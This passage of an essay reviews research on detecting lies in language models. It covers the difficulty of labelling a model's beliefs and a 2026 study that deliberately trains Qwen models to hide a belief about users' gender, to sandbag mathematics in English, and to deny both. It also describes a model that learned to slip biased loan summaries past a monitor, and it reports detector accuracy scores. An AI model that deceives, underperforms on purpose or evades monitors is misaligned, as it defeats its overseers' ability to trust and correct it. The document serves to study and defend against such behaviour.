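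Sometimes the indeterminacy does no harm. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says she has left her keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether she believes it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket, but in each case the card is at home. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether a retrained model believes that all cakes should be baked at 450°F or only the sort that professionals bake, but many of the same conclusions may follow from either belief.

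### Whether anyone can label a lie

Researchers can test a lie detector only on examples they already know to be lies or honest statements. Sorting the examples requires knowing what the model believed, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith and colleagues, argues that for current models this is difficult at best and possibly underdetermined.

The argument builds on a problem for interpretationists, that behaviour alone can't determine both what an agent believes and what it wants. We know roughly what animals want (Smith and colleagues list feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so if a dog heads for the kitchen, we can guess what it believes about the food there. But nobody is sure what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything.

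The best evidence that a person is lying is that she acts against what she says. A chatbot that only converses has no actions apart from its replies, so if it says 450°F in one reply and 350°F in another, neither can be treated as the action that exposes the other as a lie. Lying is even harder to identify when a model's beliefs shift with the prompt, as Gemini's seemed to when it took itself to be Qwen.

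Two of the paper's examples show how labels go wrong. In one dataset, the prompt told a model that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help someone build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. A wrong letter counted as deception. But Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to frustrate the user, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive them. In another experiment, one copy of a model summarised loan applications for a second copy to judge. Training rewarded the first copy for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The first copy learned to describe other applicants more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or just picked up a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely, but say that settling the question would take further investigation.

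Labelling could still work even if their argument is right. They suggest studying models that act, such as coding agents, so that researchers can compare what the models do with what they say, as Geng and colleagues did. The success of the one-belief test is also some evidence that the goals of capable models aren't completely obscure. Smolin and Wilder note that categories such as deception and scheming are useful only if researchers can elicit beliefs that predict a model's actions.

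The most direct answer so far comes from Cooney and colleagues, who set out in 2026 to build models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They first surveyed seven families of test models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and in most of them found little evidence of a belief behind the behaviour. So they trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. These models write out their reasoning before they answer.

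One type of model treats every user as a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. If a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that she is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. If she asks directly whether it thinks she is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then says it has no information. Another type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in any other language.

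To make these models, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model tidy them up. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then trained the model on the rest without the prompt. This partly addresses both of Smith and colleagues' worries. The model states its aim in its reasoning, so nobody has to guess it from the behaviour, and with the French ending the model acts on its belief, which is distinct from what it says about it.

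Written reasoning can mislead, especially when researchers have trained the model to produce it. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the models on new tasks where the belief would matter but the question didn't mention it. Among the gender models, the older Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. A comparable model from earlier work, trained to treat users as men, did so in 49%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including a hedge fund's interview puzzle that hid the mathematics in words. Even a perfectly consistent model wouldn't reach 100%, because many of these tasks have good answers that don't draw on the belief.

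The lie detectors then did badly. Cooney and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on honest and deceptive completions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
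| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

If the test models were unverified, scores like those in the last column would be hard to interpret, because a detector that finds no lie may be right. Here it is more likely that the detectors missed lies. The probe that follows a "did you lie?" question scored 0.85 on gender models that had only the system prompt and no extra training, so the fine-tuning, rather than the kind of lie, seems to have caused its drop.

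Another model that read the reasoning did much better, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by reading the reasoning, so that success was partly built in. They warn about this circularity, which means that the test set contains only lies that some method can detect and would exclude a model that conceals a belief without ever writing it down. They don't claim that behaviour, internal evidence or training history is enough by itself to verify a belief.

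Their models also differ from the cake model because training gave them a belief and a habit of denying it together, without having to overwrite anything. The cake model already had its belief before it was retrained. Cooney and colleagues list, among the possible kinds of evidence, the assumption that a model keeps widely known facts from pre-training, but whether the cake model kept 350°F is what is in doubt. They also mention undoing the training that taught a model to hide something, and warn that the new data must not reteach the belief, a familiar problem with relearning tests.

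Their method could still supply a useful comparison. Researchers could train one cake model to say 450°F while reasoning that 350°F is right, and check that it sets ovens to 350°F. There would be little reason to doubt that this model was concealing something. They could then run the same tests on a model that had only had assertion training. If it behaved like the known concealer on new tasks and had similar activations, "suppressed" would be a well-supported label. If it used 450°F for everything and kept only a trace of 350°F that didn't affect its behaviour, the comparison would show that it differs from a concealer but would not settle whether that trace is a belief.
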